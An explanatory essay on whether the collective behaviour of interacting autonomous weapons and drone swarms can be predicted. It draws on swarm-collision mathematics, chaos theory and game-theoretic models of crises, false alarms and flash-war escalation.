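# Predicting the Collective Behaviour of Interacting Autonomous Weapons

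## What it means to predict weapons that react to one another

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by a human operator. Simple ones have existed for years. Scharre, Horowitz and Sayler (2015) report in *Autonomous Weapons at the UN* that more than thirty countries operate human-supervised systems of this kind, mostly to shoot down incoming rockets and missiles. Newer designs search wide areas and work in groups. As they spread, they will meet one another, and each weapon's behaviour will then depend partly on what the others do. Mathematicians, engineers, wargamers and diplomats have tried to work out how far anyone can predict the result, but they do not always mean the same thing by "predict".

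The definition above is close to the US Department of Defense's, which Lundgren and Wood (2026) use as their example of the standard view in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*. It covers radar-homing missiles and even landmines. Some writers want a stricter definition, for instance one that requires the weapon to learn while in use. Lundgren and Wood object that such a requirement settles later debates in advance, because a weapon that alters its own program in the field almost certainly cannot pass the checks that militaries require. The objection matters for prediction because researchers should have to find out whether an autonomous weapon is unpredictable, rather than assume it by definition.

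What counts as one weapon is also ambiguous. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the United Nations' expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), describes such a weapon as a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components". Under that wording, a hundred linked drones might be a single system, and "we tested the system" could refer to one drone or to all of them.

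A swarm is a group of autonomous vehicles that coordinate by reacting to one another, with little or no central direction. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) describes an October 2016 demonstration in which the US Department of Defense flew 103 small Perdix drones that made decisions collectively and adapted their formation in flight.

Groups of weapons that react to one another can show emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour that arises from their interaction and is not evident from the rules each member follows. For example, suppose ten drones form a line along a coast. The two at the ends stay where they are, and once a second each of the other eight moves to the midpoint between its two neighbours. However unevenly they start, the drones are almost evenly spaced within a minute or so, although none is programmed with the length of the coast or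 the size of the group. If one of the eight is removed, the others close the gap. Emergent behaviour need not be unforeseeable, since a mathematician could have derived all this from the rule beforehand.

### Who holds the software

A single developer usually has all the code for one swarm and can run the whole group in simulation, fly it, change a rule and fly it again. The group may still behave unexpectedly, but not because anyone has withheld information from the developer.

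Friendly systems from different manufacturers, services or allies are harder to predict. The American research organisation CNA (2017) reported that the US military's persistent trouble getting its advanced systems to work together raises the risk of fratricide (attacks on one's own side) and civilian casualties, and thought that autonomy could make the trouble worse. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes an incident from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that illustrates the problem, although one side had a human pilot. An American Patriot air defence battery locked its radar onto an American F-16, and the pilot fired on the battery and destroyed the radar. In principle, though, someone on the friendly side can collect both programs and test them together.

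It is hard to predict how opposing autonomous weapons will react to one another. Scharre notes that competitors are unlikely to share their algorithms, and that an enemy can exploit a weapon whose behaviour is easy to anticipate. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, similarly notes that a commander would not want friendly weapons to act too predictably. Some of the unpredictability between opponents is therefore deliberate.

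### Course, odds and bounds

A prediction can state exactly what will happen, including which drone goes where and when. Or it can give the probabilities of different outcomes, or set bounds that no outcome will cross. Being unable to make one of these kinds of prediction does not mean the others are impossible.

Imagine two drones that patrol a corridor one kilometre long and reset the gap between them once a second. If the gap is g kilometres, the next gap is 4g(1 − g). Below 750 metres the gap widens, and above 750 metres it shrinks. From 300 metres the drones go to 840 metres, then to 538, 994 and 22. The rule contains no element of chance. Even so, an error in measuring the first gap doubles each second on average, and a mistake of one millimetre grows to the size of the corridor in about twenty seconds. Mathematicians call this chaos: deterministic motion in which tiny differences at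 the start grow exponentially, so that exact forecasts soon fail. (The rule is a textbook case, the logistic map.)

The odds are easy to predict by comparison. From almost any starting gap, the share of time that the drones spend less than x kilometres apart settles at (2/π) arcsin √x, which is one third for 250 metres and about one sixteenth for ten metres. The gap never exceeds one kilometre, so an engineer can guarantee that the drones will stay within radio range if their radios reach that far. But the gap eventually falls below any given distance, so the engineer can offer only odds on collisions.

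Calculating those odds requires the rule the drones follow or a long record of them following it, and both may be unavailable for an opponent's weapons. Limits on what the weapons can do are more robust when they depend on hardware. The Harpy, a munition that circles for more than two and a half hours looking for radars, destroys itself when it strikes. A hundred Harpies can therefore attack at most a hundred targets, whatever software the enemy uses. Scharre contrasts the Harpy with a hypothetical drone that carries several missiles and could keep hitting the wrong targets until its missiles ran out. Such limits are crude, and they do not cover how a government responds once its radars start being destroyed.

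Predictability is also different from explainability. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020) calls a system predictable if it does what people expect, and understandable if it does so for intelligible reasons. The drones in the corridor are explainable, since their program is one line of algebra, but nobody can say where they will be in a minute. A trained neural network can be predictable without being explainable. Even its operators do not fully understand what it has learned, as UNIDIR observes, but its error rate may hardly change over thousands of trials in steady conditions, which an opponent has every reason to disrupt.

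### Why testing each weapon is not enough

An engineer who wants the ten drones on the coast to respond faster might make each one travel one and a half times the distance to the midpoint. A drone tested alone between two fixed markers would pass, because although it overshoots, its error halves every second. In the line, each drone's correction disturbs its neighbours, whose corrections then disturb it, and the error nearly doubles every second. A nudge of one centimetre becomes a swing of more than a hundred metres in under twenty seconds. More tests with fixed markers would never expose the fault, because it occurs only when other drones react.

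This is feedback, and simple rules can produce it. Altmann and Sauer cite two booksellers on Amazon whose pricing programs pushed an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million in April 2011. It would be enough for one program to charge 1 per cent less than the other shop and the other to charge 30 per cent more, since each round would then multiply the price by about 1.29. Testing either rule against a fixed price would not reveal the problem.

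Testing weapons together instead of singly is difficult because there are so many combinations. Twenty types of weapon make 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three, and more than a million combinations in total. Testers would also have to repeat tests after any software update, and they cannot include the enemy's types, which matter most.

The number of encounters also makes prediction harder. Scharre reports that sixty Patriot batteries took part in the 2003 invasion while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so the possible encounters between a battery and a friendly aircraft ran into the millions. A fault that occurs once in a million encounters has an 86 per cent chance of occurring at least once in two million. The Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft out of only eleven engagements. Anyone estimating the odds of failure must therefore first choose whether to count engagements, which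 gives a rate of 18 per cent, or encounters, which gives a minute one.

The best-known account of why designers miss such faults is the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984). Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. The parts of such a system interact in ways nobody planned or can see, and there is no slack between them, so trouble in one passes straight to the next. The standard illustration is the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In Scharre's retelling, moisture from a leaky seal shut off two water pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve in their line closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown it. A pressure valve then opened as designed but stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All of this took thirteen seconds. The operators took eight minutes to discover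 the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to find the stuck one. Each fault was minor, and engineers could have prevented any of them.

Proponents of high reliability theory dispute Perrow's pessimism. They point to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where disciplined organisations run hazardous technology with few accidents. UNIDIR doubts that this lesson transfers to weapons designed to work largely without direct human control. That doubt seems fair, but Perrow's account is still weak as a forecast. Any fault with a fixed chance of occurring will occur eventually, so "inevitable" means little without a rate, and Scharre concedes that designers often cannot estimate the rate. The theory gives a reason to distrust a clean test record but no odds or bounds to replace it. Perrow also based it on plants whose staff all wanted them to run safely, whereas a weapon has an enemy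 trying to make it fail.

### The claim about opposing swarms

Altmann, a physicist, and Sauer, a scholar of international relations, applied this reasoning to its most dangerous case. They start with the need for speed, which gives militaries a strong incentive to leave the reaction to software. Remote control can add a delay of a few seconds and human deliberation a few minutes, and a side that waits may lose its weapons before it decides what to do.

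Suppose a severe political crisis brings two swarms close together. The software on each side has to respond to signs of attack within a split second, by evading or perhaps by counter-attacking, because a swarm that responds too slowly may not survive. One swarm then detects a false sign of attack, such as sunlight glinting like a rocket flame, a sudden move by the other side, or a malfunction. It reacts, the other swarm reacts in turn, and they start shooting without orders from either government.

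During the Cold War, warning systems several times reported nuclear attacks that were not happening. Missiles took ten to thirty minutes to arrive and bombers took hours, so people had time to check the warnings, and they did not retaliate. Swarms at close quarters leave no time to check, and there is no authority above the two states that can order them to stop.

Altmann and Sauer conclude from this that the interaction of fully autonomous swarms "would be unpredictable", and that it could turn a crisis into war or make an existing war more violent. They limit this conclusion to cases where both sides have such weapons. It also does not extend to every automated weapon. Scharre and colleagues had acknowledged that air and missile defences might stabilise a crisis by making an attack less tempting.

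Many of the fears about interacting autonomous weapons centre on a "flash war", a hypothesised escalation between automated systems that is too fast for people to stop. The comparison is with the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading algorithms helped to drive American share prices down by nearly a tenth in minutes. Scharre and colleagues drew this comparison in April 2015 without using the term "flash war". Its earliest known use is in the title of a talk that Scharre gave in Geneva on 11 April 2016, which UNIDIR cited the same year, but it is uncertain whether he coined it. Altmann and Sauer wrote only of a flash crash. By September 2018 Scharre was using "flash war" in *Foreign Policy*, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) repeats the underlying worry almost unchanged.

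Altmann and Sauer call encounters between autonomous weapons unpredictable because nobody can rehearse them or work out all their possible outcomes in advance. That is a good reason to give up on predicting the exact course of an encounter, but it leaves open whether one could still estimate odds or set bounds. For example, software that permits a swarm to evade but never to fire first sets a bound on its behaviour, provided that the software works and the swarm can tell who fired first.

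The escalation part of the argument does not really depend on unpredictability, because speed and secrecy are enough to make even predictable escalation dangerous. If two swarms both followed the rule "return fire at once", a single mistaken shot would lead to a battle every time, and anyone who had read both programs could have predicted this.

Two claims therefore need evidence. The first is that nobody could estimate the odds or bounds of what opposing swarms would do, let alone forecast the exact course of events. The second is that a false alarm between the swarms would spread faster than people could stop it. Altmann and Sauer supported both claims by analogy with stock exchanges, booksellers and Cold War radar rooms, and offered no data on swarms fighting each other.

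## The mathematics of colliding swarms

Mechanics partly determines whether anyone can set bounds on what happens when two swarms meet. Physicists at the US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) have written equations for colliding swarms and derived their consequences. Although the modelled swarms are unarmed and follow simple rules, only some features of their collisions can be calculated in advance. Others cannot be predicted even with perfect knowledge of both sides' software.

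### Equations for a swarm

Hindes, Edwards and colleagues (2021), in *Critical transition for colliding swarms*, treat each vehicle, or agent, as a point of unit mass on a flat plane. The acceleration of agent i is

(α − β|vᵢ|²) vᵢ − λ Σⱼ ∇ᵢU(rᵢⱼ)

The first part depends only on the agent's own velocity, vᵢ, and speed, |vᵢ|. The constant α sets the strength of self-propulsion, and β sets the damping, which grows with speed. Propulsion and damping balance at a speed of √(α/β), so an agent with no neighbours settles at that speed and keeps its direction.

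The second part is the influence of the other agents. Σⱼ means a sum over every other agent j, and rᵢⱼ is the distance between agents i and j. U is a potential, which works like height on a hillside. ∇ᵢU is the slope where agent i stands, and the minus sign makes the agent accelerate downhill. The constant λ is the coupling, which sets how strongly one agent's motion depends on another's.

For U, the NRL group uses the Morse potential,

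U(r) = C e^(−r/l) − e^(−r)

The first term is a repulsion of strength C and range l that keeps agents from colliding. The second is an attraction that holds the flock together. Its strength and range are both 1, so distances are measured in units of the attraction's range. With C = 10/9 and l = 0.75, two agents repel each other when closer than 1.18 units and attract each other when further apart. Both forces fade quickly with distance, so two flocks have almost no effect on each other until they are close.

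The sum covers the agents of both swarms, and each agent responds to an enemy exactly as it does to a friend. Hindes and colleagues defend this as a baseline for swarms built from similar machines. The assumption is odd for a battle, and their later work relaxes it.

### Merging, scattering and milling

*The Dynamics of Interacting Swarms* (Kolon and Schwartz, 2018), an earlier NRL study, reports 400 simulated collisions between two flocks of 25 agents, with varying coupling and angles of approach. In some runs the flocks merged and flew on together, and in others they scattered, leaving in different directions. In the rest they formed a mill, in which all the agents circle a stationary common centre.

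Kolon and Schwartz sorted these outcomes by polarisation, which is the length of the vector sum of all the velocities divided by the sum of the speeds. It is close to 1 when all the agents fly the same way and close to 0 in a mill. Weak coupling mostly gave scattering unless the flocks were already flying almost parallel, intermediate coupling gave merging, and strong coupling gave milling. They saw a defensive use for milling, because drawing an attacker into a mill stops its advance.

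They then made each agent react to where the others had been a moment earlier, as any real drone must. Even a short delay of 0.2 time units, in which an agent covers less than a tenth of the attraction range, almost eliminated merging. An opponent could also cause such a delay deliberately, for instance by slowing the swarm's communications.

### The critical coupling

Hindes and colleagues asked how strong the coupling must be for two swarms to capture each other in a mill. Their reasoning is easiest to follow with one agent in each swarm.

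Suppose two agents circle a common centre at radius a, on opposite sides, so that they are 2a apart. To stay on the circle at speed v, each needs an inward acceleration of v²/a. Attraction supplies λF(2a), where F(r) = e^(−r) − (C/l) e^(−r/l) is the net pull at distance r. A circular orbit therefore requires

v²/λ = a F(2a)

The right-hand side is negative at small radii, where the agents repel each other. As the radius grows, it rises to a peak and then falls toward zero. For C = 10/9 and l = 0.75, the peak is 0.03654, at a radius of about 1.25. With α = 1 and β = 5, v² is 0.2, so an orbit can exist only if λ is at least 0.2/0.03654, or 5.473. In simulations, the first mills appeared at λ = 5.476.

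Just above this value there are two possible orbits. If an agent drifts outwards from the inner orbit, the pull is stronger than the orbit requires and the agent returns, whereas an agent that drifts outwards from the outer orbit escapes. The inner orbit is a limit cycle, a closed path to which nearby paths return. As λ falls, the two orbits move closer together until they merge and vanish in a saddle-node bifurcation. This is a critical transition, because a slight change in the coupling removes a kind of behaviour.

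With 50 agents on each side, every agent acts on 99 others, and the equations become unmanageable. Hindes and colleagues noticed that simulated flocks spread their agents almost evenly over a circle and roughly keep that shape as they begin to turn around each other. They therefore replaced each flock with a rigid disc, whose radius follows from the condition that the forces on an agent at the edge must balance. At the centre of an evenly filled disc, the forces from the flock's own members cancel. The centre then moves like a single agent under the pull of the other disc, and the condition for an orbit is

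2v²/(λN) = A E(A)

N is the total number of agents in the two flocks, A is the radius of the orbit, and E(A) is the average pull of one agent in the opposite disc. The right-hand side again has a peak. If its height is M, the critical coupling is 2v²/(NM), where M depends only on C and l.

The coupling needed for capture is proportional to the square of the speed and inversely proportional to the number of agents. Flocks that fly twice as fast need four times the coupling to capture each other. If the number of agents in each flock doubles, the flocks must fly about 1.4 times as fast to avoid capture. Hindes and colleagues compare the result to escape velocity, the speed a rocket needs to leave a planet.

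Schwartz, Edwards and Hindes (2021), in *Interacting Swarm Sensing and Stabilization*, checked the formula against simulations of 10 to 100 agents in total and found good agreement, even when a swarm of 40 met one of 60. They also report preliminary tests in which small real drones and simulated ones formed mills together.

### Why a bound is easier than a map

The outcome of a collision also depends on how squarely the flocks meet. Hindes and colleagues measured this by the offset, the distance by which the centres of the two flocks would miss each other if no forces acted. They simulated about 15,000 combinations of offset and coupling for two flocks of 50. Head-on collisions needed a coupling of about 0.19 to produce a mill, and collisions with an offset of 7 units needed about 0.35. Across all offsets, the lowest coupling that produced a mill was 0.13.

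Predicting whether colliding swarms will form a mill requires knowing which starting states lead to one. Each agent has two numbers for its position and two for its velocity, so the possible states of 100 agents form a 400-dimensional space. Hindes and colleagues say there is generally no systematic way to find which of these states lead to a mill except by running many simulations.

The lower bound avoids the problem because it depends only on whether a stable orbit exists. Without one, no approach can end in a stable orbit, whatever the offset. Even when one exists, a given pair of flocks may still miss it, which is why head-on collisions need more than the minimum.

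This bound is rigorous for two agents, but for flocks it depends on the disc approximation and on a conjecture that a mill forms if and only if the discs can circle each other stably. The simulations support the conjecture but do not prove it. The disc approximation also describes only the first turns of the encounter, because the flocks later stretch out and blend into each other.

Hindes and colleagues point out that wind and sensor noise would make a bound that covers every offset more useful, since nobody could control the offset exactly. Delay is a more serious problem because earlier simulations suggest that it lowers the critical coupling, so an engineer who relied on the formula could rule out capture when it was still possible. The bound would need to be recalculated with the delay included.

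### Turning an opponent around

Agents in the 2021 model have no destination. *Redirecting counter-moving swarms through collision* (Hindes, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent a preferred velocity and lets the two swarms respond to each other differently. When a red swarm meets a blue one, the two either scatter or lock into a single formation. If the forces are mutual and the swarms differ only in size and preferred velocity, the formation travels at the average of all the agents' preferred velocities. A fast red swarm can therefore make a slower blue one reverse.

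The number of red agents this takes does not depend on the number of blue agents. The combined pull of the red agents must overcome each blue agent's own drive towards its preferred velocity, and adding blue agents does not weaken the pull on any one of them. For a blue swarm of 20 wheeled robots, the theory gave a minimum of 7.08 red robots, and seven were enough in simulations.

However, red must reduce the average velocity to zero or reverse it. Seven red robots facing 20 blue ones must aim to travel about 2.9 times as fast as blue. To reverse 200, they would have to aim for about 29 times blue's speed, which is probably faster than the hardware allows.

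The 2026 paper also covers a chase, in which red agents are attracted to blue ones and blue agents are repelled by red ones. Red can steer blue in a stable way only if

(N_B × a)/α_R > (N_R × b)/α_B

N_B and N_R are the numbers of blue and red agents, a is the strength of red's attraction to blue, and b is the strength of blue's repulsion from red. The constants α_B and α_R measure how firmly each side's agents hold to their preferred velocities. In this case a larger red swarm does worse, because it repels blue more strongly. With a = 0.06, b = 0.07, α_R = 4 and α_B = 3.3, the red swarm can be at most 71 per cent of the size of the blue swarm. Simulated collisions agreed with this limit.

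This bound holds whatever the swarms' shapes, internal forces and preferred velocities. But red's engineers would have to estimate two of its terms, b and α_B, because they are properties of blue's software. That may be feasible, because *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) cites earlier work that used a neural network to infer an opposing swarm's characteristics from its movements. An estimate would remain valid only until blue changed its settings.

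### Chaos after capture

The critical coupling concerns whether two swarms can form a mill, not how the agents move within it. Kamimoto, Hindes and Schwartz (2023), in *The Chaotic Milling Behaviors of Interacting Swarms After Collision*, simulated pairs of swarms with 50 agents each. They raised only the repulsion strength C, keeping the coupling at 0.1, the offset at 4 and the repulsion range at 0.5.

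At C = 0.51 the motion was periodic, repeating at regular intervals. At 0.70 it was quasi-periodic, combining regular cycles without ever repeating exactly. At 0.89 it was chaotic. To measure the complexity of the motion, Kamimoto and colleagues recorded the positions and velocities of all the agents over time and found the fewest fixed patterns, or modes, that could reproduce 95 per cent of the variance when combined in changing proportions. This took four modes at C = 0.51, six at 0.70 and about 140 at 0.89.

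A large number of modes does not prove chaos, so they also used a test devised by the mathematicians Georg Gottwald and Ian Melbourne. It needs only one series of measurements, in this case the y-coordinate of a randomly chosen agent. Imagine a walker who takes one step for each measurement, with a length equal to the measured value, and turns by the same angle a each time. After n steps the walker's coordinates are

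P(n) = Σ φ(j) cos(ja) and Q(n) = Σ φ(j) sin(ja)

where φ(j) is the jth measurement and the sums run from 1 to n. If the underlying motion is regular, the walker stays within a limited area. If it is chaotic, the walker wanders off as if at random, and the mean squared distance covered grows in proportion to the number of steps. The test summarises this growth as a number K, which is near 0 for regular motion and near 1 for chaos. An unlucky choice of angle can mislead it, so Kamimoto and colleagues took the median result from 100 angles.

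K stayed low up to a C of about 0.81 to 0.83 and indicated chaos from about 0.84. In *On the Validity of the 0-1 Test for Chaos*, Gottwald and Melbourne (2009) proved that, with probability one, the test gives 0 for periodic and quasi-periodic motion and 1 for sufficiently chaotic motion. The proof assumes ideal, endless data, but simulations provide only a finite series.

Kamimoto and colleagues had not seen a transition to chaos in a single swarm under the same equations. If that holds generally, a developer could test either swarm alone indefinitely without finding the chaos that appears when the two meet. The researchers varied only C, though, so the threshold of 0.84 is specific to the values they chose for the other settings.

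### How far ahead a forecast can reach

In chaotic motion, small errors grow exponentially at an average rate called the largest Lyapunov exponent, written here as γ. Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, in *Predictability*, give the resulting limit on forecasts. If the initial error is δ and the forecaster can tolerate an error of Δ, the forecast is useful for a time of roughly

T = (1/γ) ln(Δ/δ)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The quantity 1/γ is the growth time, in which an error becomes about 2.7 times larger. For the two drones in the one-kilometre corridor, γ is about 0.69 per second, and ln(1,000,000)/0.69 gives the limit of twenty seconds for an initial error of one millimetre.

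Suppose a forecaster can locate every drone in a chaotic mill to within 10 centimetres and needs to predict their positions to within 10 metres. The error can grow by a factor of 100, so the forecast lasts ln 100, or 4.6, growth times. Sensors ten times as accurate extend it to 6.9, and every further tenfold improvement adds the same 2.3 growth times. To double the original horizon, the forecaster would have to locate each drone to within a millimetre.

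Halving γ would also double the horizon, with no change in the sensors. A developer who controls both swarms could try this by weakening the repulsion, and in Kamimoto and colleagues' mills the chaos disappears below C ≈ 0.84. Someone facing an enemy swarm controls only their own swarm's side of the interaction.

Converting growth times into seconds requires a value for γ, which the test for chaos does not supply. *A New Test for Chaos*, which introduced the test, accepts this limitation. *Prediction of chaotic dynamics from data* (Magri, Novoa and Özalp, 2026) describes a direct method, which is to run a simulation until it settles down, start a second copy with a tiny change, and plot the logarithm of the distance between the two runs against time. The slope of the straight part is γ. This is easy for anyone who has both sides' software, or a good model of it.

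Researchers have begun to measure such exponents in other swarm models. *Self-propulsion in the 1D swarmalator model* (2026) covers agents that move around a ring while synchronising an internal rhythm. As their speed rises, a group of 100 agents passes through three orderly states and then becomes chaotic. The study calculates both the largest exponent and the share of starting conditions that lead to chaos. That share gives the odds of chaos, which remain meaningful even when the agents' exact paths can't be predicted.

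### What remains predictable

A chaotic mill still has a stationary centre, so a forecaster who cannot predict where a given drone will be in a minute may be able to predict where the mill will be and roughly how many drones will be on its northern side. Magri and colleagues make the same point about turbulent fluids, where a tiny disturbance can change the whole detailed flow but leave its long-term statistics almost unchanged.

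Boffetta and colleagues describe a system of many chaotic units, each of which responds to the average of all the others. Small errors grow at a rate of about 0.17 per time step, but larger errors in the group average grow at only about 0.007. At the slower rate, the same proportional improvement in accuracy adds about 24 times as much time to a forecast of the average. This slow growth was barely visible with 10,000 units and became clear only as the number rose towards ten million, so we should not expect the same benefit from a swarm of 50 drones.

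In the more ordinary kind of chaos, the average fluctuates around a steady value, and the fluctuations shrink with the square root of the number of units. The average of 100 drones would fluctuate about a tenth as much as a single drone. The average is then accurate enough for many purposes, such as estimating how many drones a defender will face on one side.

Some kinds of chaos leave a swarm more orderly than others. *Intermittent Flocking and Fractal Collective Order Induced by Time-Varying Delays* (2026) compares two kinds in simulated agents whose reaction delays vary over time. In laminar chaos, each agent holds a nearly constant heading for long stretches between irregular changes, and the group can be almost completely aligned. The group is much less orderly in turbulent chaos. An analyst therefore has to check whether a group-level quantity is steady before relying on it.

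The formula for the forecast horizon also applies only while errors are small. Boffetta and colleagues found that in a simulated two-dimensional turbulent flow, error growth was no longer exponential for about half of the useful forecast time. When the forecast failed by the usual measure, most of the large vortices were still in nearly the right places, so how long a forecast lasts depends partly on what the forecaster needs to know.

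### What the equations leave out

None of these agents can shoot, but in a real engagement the swarms would lose drones as they met, and a destroyed drone would no longer push or pull on the others. If two equal swarms have a coupling 50 per cent above the minimum for capture and each loses a third of its drones before they meet, the formula for the critical coupling suggests that the minimum would rise by half, eliminating the margin. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) is one of several recent simulation studies that include losses on both sides.

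The equations also include no decisions about targets and no rule for when to open fire, so they cannot show whether a false alarm would start a battle. But they do count against the broadest version of Altmann and Sauer's claim, because the motion of two interacting swarms can be bounded even where its exact course is chaotic. The bounds are useful only to someone who knows or can estimate the constants for both swarms.

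Those constants stay fixed throughout each simulated collision, whereas real opponents would choose them. A commander who knew the critical coupling could order a swarm to avoid capture by flying faster or reacting less strongly to its neighbours. The other side could anticipate this and change its own settings. If both sides keep learning from each encounter, the learning can become chaotic.

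## Game theory applied to autonomous weapons

Game theory is the mathematics of decisions in which each player's best choice depends on what the others choose. A game consists of the players, their available strategies (complete plans of action), and payoffs, numbers measuring how good or bad each combination of strategies would be for each player. The usual prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own.

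Researchers have used game theory to study whether armed machines will start a battle in a crisis, and to study tactics within a battle. It can sometimes set firm bounds in tactical problems, but in crises it mostly shows how much the outcome depends on what each side believes about the other.

### A crisis that neither side wants

The standard model of such a crisis comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational sides that both prefer peace could still attack out of fear of each other. The version in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot for fear that the other is about to, and each knows that the other has this fear.

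Suppose swarms from two states, Blue and Red, face each other in a crisis, and each side can either hold fire or strike. The table gives illustrative payoffs for Blue, and Red's are the mirror image.

| | Red holds | Red strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **Blue holds** | 0 | −10 |
| **Blue strikes** | −2 | −6 |

Peace is the best outcome for both sides. Even a successful first strike leaves Blue worse off than peace would, but much better off than waiting and losing its swarm on the ground.

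If Blue thinks that Red will strike with probability p, Blue's expected loss from holding is 10p. Its expected loss from striking is 2(1 − p) + 6p, which is 2 + 4p. Striking therefore has the lower expected loss when 10p is more than 2 + 4p, that is, when p is more than 1/3.

The game has an equilibrium in which both sides hold, because a side that struck alone would lose 2 instead of nothing. It has another in which both strike, because a side that held alone would lose 10 instead of 6. There is also an unstable equilibrium in which each side strikes with probability 1/3. Both governments prefer the equilibrium in which both hold, but either will strike if it thinks the other's probability of striking is above 1/3.

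Schelling asked whether small fears would reinforce each other until they became large. In his model, each side had a fixed chance of attacking when it should not, through irrationality, misjudgement or accident, and the danger either stayed at its original level or jumped to certainty. In his example, peace was worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and suffering a surprise attack −0.5. If each side had a 20 per cent chance of attacking irrationally, neither had any reason to attack deliberately. If either side's chance rose above 50 per cent, both attacked at once.

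### False alarms

Schelling did find a more gradual route to war through warning systems. A more sensitive system detects more real attacks but also produces more false alarms, for example by registering a seagull as a bomber. A government that becomes more afraid of attack will accept more false alarms, so it becomes more likely to attack by mistake. The other side then has more reason to fear an attack and to accept more false alarms itself.

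In the crisis game, holding can be Blue's best response to a warning even when its sensor is quite good. Suppose the sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of crises without one. Red attacks deliberately in 0.1 per cent of crises. In 100,000 crises, the sensor will detect 99 attacks and give 999 false alarms. The chance of an attack after a warning is therefore only 9 per cent, well below the 1/3 threshold, so Blue should hold.

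Now suppose Red hands the decision to a machine that strikes whenever its own, equally good sensor gives a warning. Red will then attack in about 1.1 per cent of crises, mostly because of false alarms. In 100,000 crises, Blue's sensor will correctly warn of 1,088 attacks and give 989 false alarms. A warning now means a 52 per cent chance of attack, and Blue should strike. Blue's warnings are more likely to be correct because Red attacks more often, even though Blue's sensor has not improved.

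Red can make the same calculation about Blue. After a warning, each side should hold if it expects the other to hold, and strike if it expects the other to strike. Both policies are self-consistent, and game theory alone does not determine which will occur. About 0.2 per cent of crises lead to an attack under the policy of holding, compared with 2.2 per cent under the policy of striking.

The second policy depends on surprise, because the payoff of −2 assumes that Blue's strike disables Red's swarm before it can respond. But a machine that strikes on false alarms will presumably strike on real ones too. If Blue expects Red's machine to return fire in time, Blue's payoff from striking is −6 whatever Red was going to do. Striking is then the better choice only if the chance of attack is above 60 per cent, so a 52 per cent chance is not enough. In this example, both sides will therefore keep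 a policy of striking on warning only if each thinks it can disable the other's swarm before it can respond. They cannot both be right, but both may believe it, especially if each keeps its fastest weapons secret.

Better sensors can make war more likely. If both sides cut their false alarms from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, a warning means a 50 per cent chance of attack even when the other side's policy is to hold. The sensors are then reliable enough that each side should strike on a warning, which doubles the share of crises that lead to an attack from 0.2 to 0.4 per cent. Schelling also noted that some improvements in warning systems leave both sides worse off. In his model, two identical sides could even prefer to have no warning systems, if they could enforce such a deal.

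### Handing the decision to fast machines

The crisis game also shows how much a side gives up when its machine leaves no time to check a warning. Suppose each commander can consult a second, independent sensor of the same quality and strikes only if both give a warning. A false alarm will pass both checks once in 10,000 crises, and the share of crises that lead to an attack falls from 2.2 per cent to 0.22 per cent. A machine could also consult two sensors within milliseconds, but a glint of sunlight that triggers a false alarm in one camera will probably trigger one in another at the same moment. A minute later, the glint may have gone.

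Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, describe a well-known case in which a person did have time. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported the launch of five American nuclear missiles, with its highest level of confidence. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, put the odds that the attack was real at about even and reported a malfunction. A machine with the payoffs in the table would have struck at those odds. (For a nuclear war the payoffs would be very different, and the threshold for striking should be much higher.)

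Speed also makes waiting more frightening. As Horowitz and colleagues point out, a state that fights at human speed could lose to a faster opponent before its leaders understand what is happening. Its government might respond by putting its forces on higher alert, authorizing field commanders to fire, or planning to strike first. In the crisis game, this fear increases the loss from being struck while holding. If that loss is 14 instead of 10, striking becomes the better choice once the chance of attack exceeds 1/5 instead of 1/3.

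A government may also delegate the decision as a threat. *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) describes a hypothetical naval blockade of autonomous weapons that will attack any foreign vessel within a set distance. The defender announces that it has switched them to autonomous mode. An approaching fleet can no longer hope that the defender will back down, so the blockade works as a tripwire. This might deter an attack because, in the crisis game, a machine that is certain to return fire raises the enemy's threshold for striking from 1/3 to 3/5.

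Sacks considers the blockade most stable when the weapons behave predictably and the approaching side knows it. If the weapons are unreliable but the approaching side believes they are reliable, the defender is bluffing. If they are reliable but the defender has failed to communicate this, the approaching side has to guess what will happen when it crosses the line. If the weapons are unreliable and communication has also failed, neither side knows what will happen.

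The message is hard to send convincingly because the defender also has reasons to keep its weapons' behaviour secret. Sacks adds that neural networks are opaque, which makes it difficult to promise how they will act. A machine that returns fire after a hit deters attacks, while one that strikes on a warning adds the danger of false alarms. The enemy may be unable to tell the two apart.

### The case for patient machines

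Horowitz and colleagues argue that automation could also give leaders more time. Software that interprets large amounts of sensor data could reassure a government that no surprise attack is under way. An enemy that knows its preparations are visible also has less reason to attempt a surprise attack. Horowitz (2026) adds in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that if software recognises a missile launch sooner, leaders have longer to consider their response. He also doubts that militaries will rush to give up control, because they want weapons that work and leaders want to keep their options open.

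These arguments concern automated detection more than automated response. Horowitz and colleagues acknowledge that automation may help when only one side uses it but do harm when both use it to react at machine speed. Detecting a threat a minute sooner does not help a commander if the enemy has also become a minute faster.

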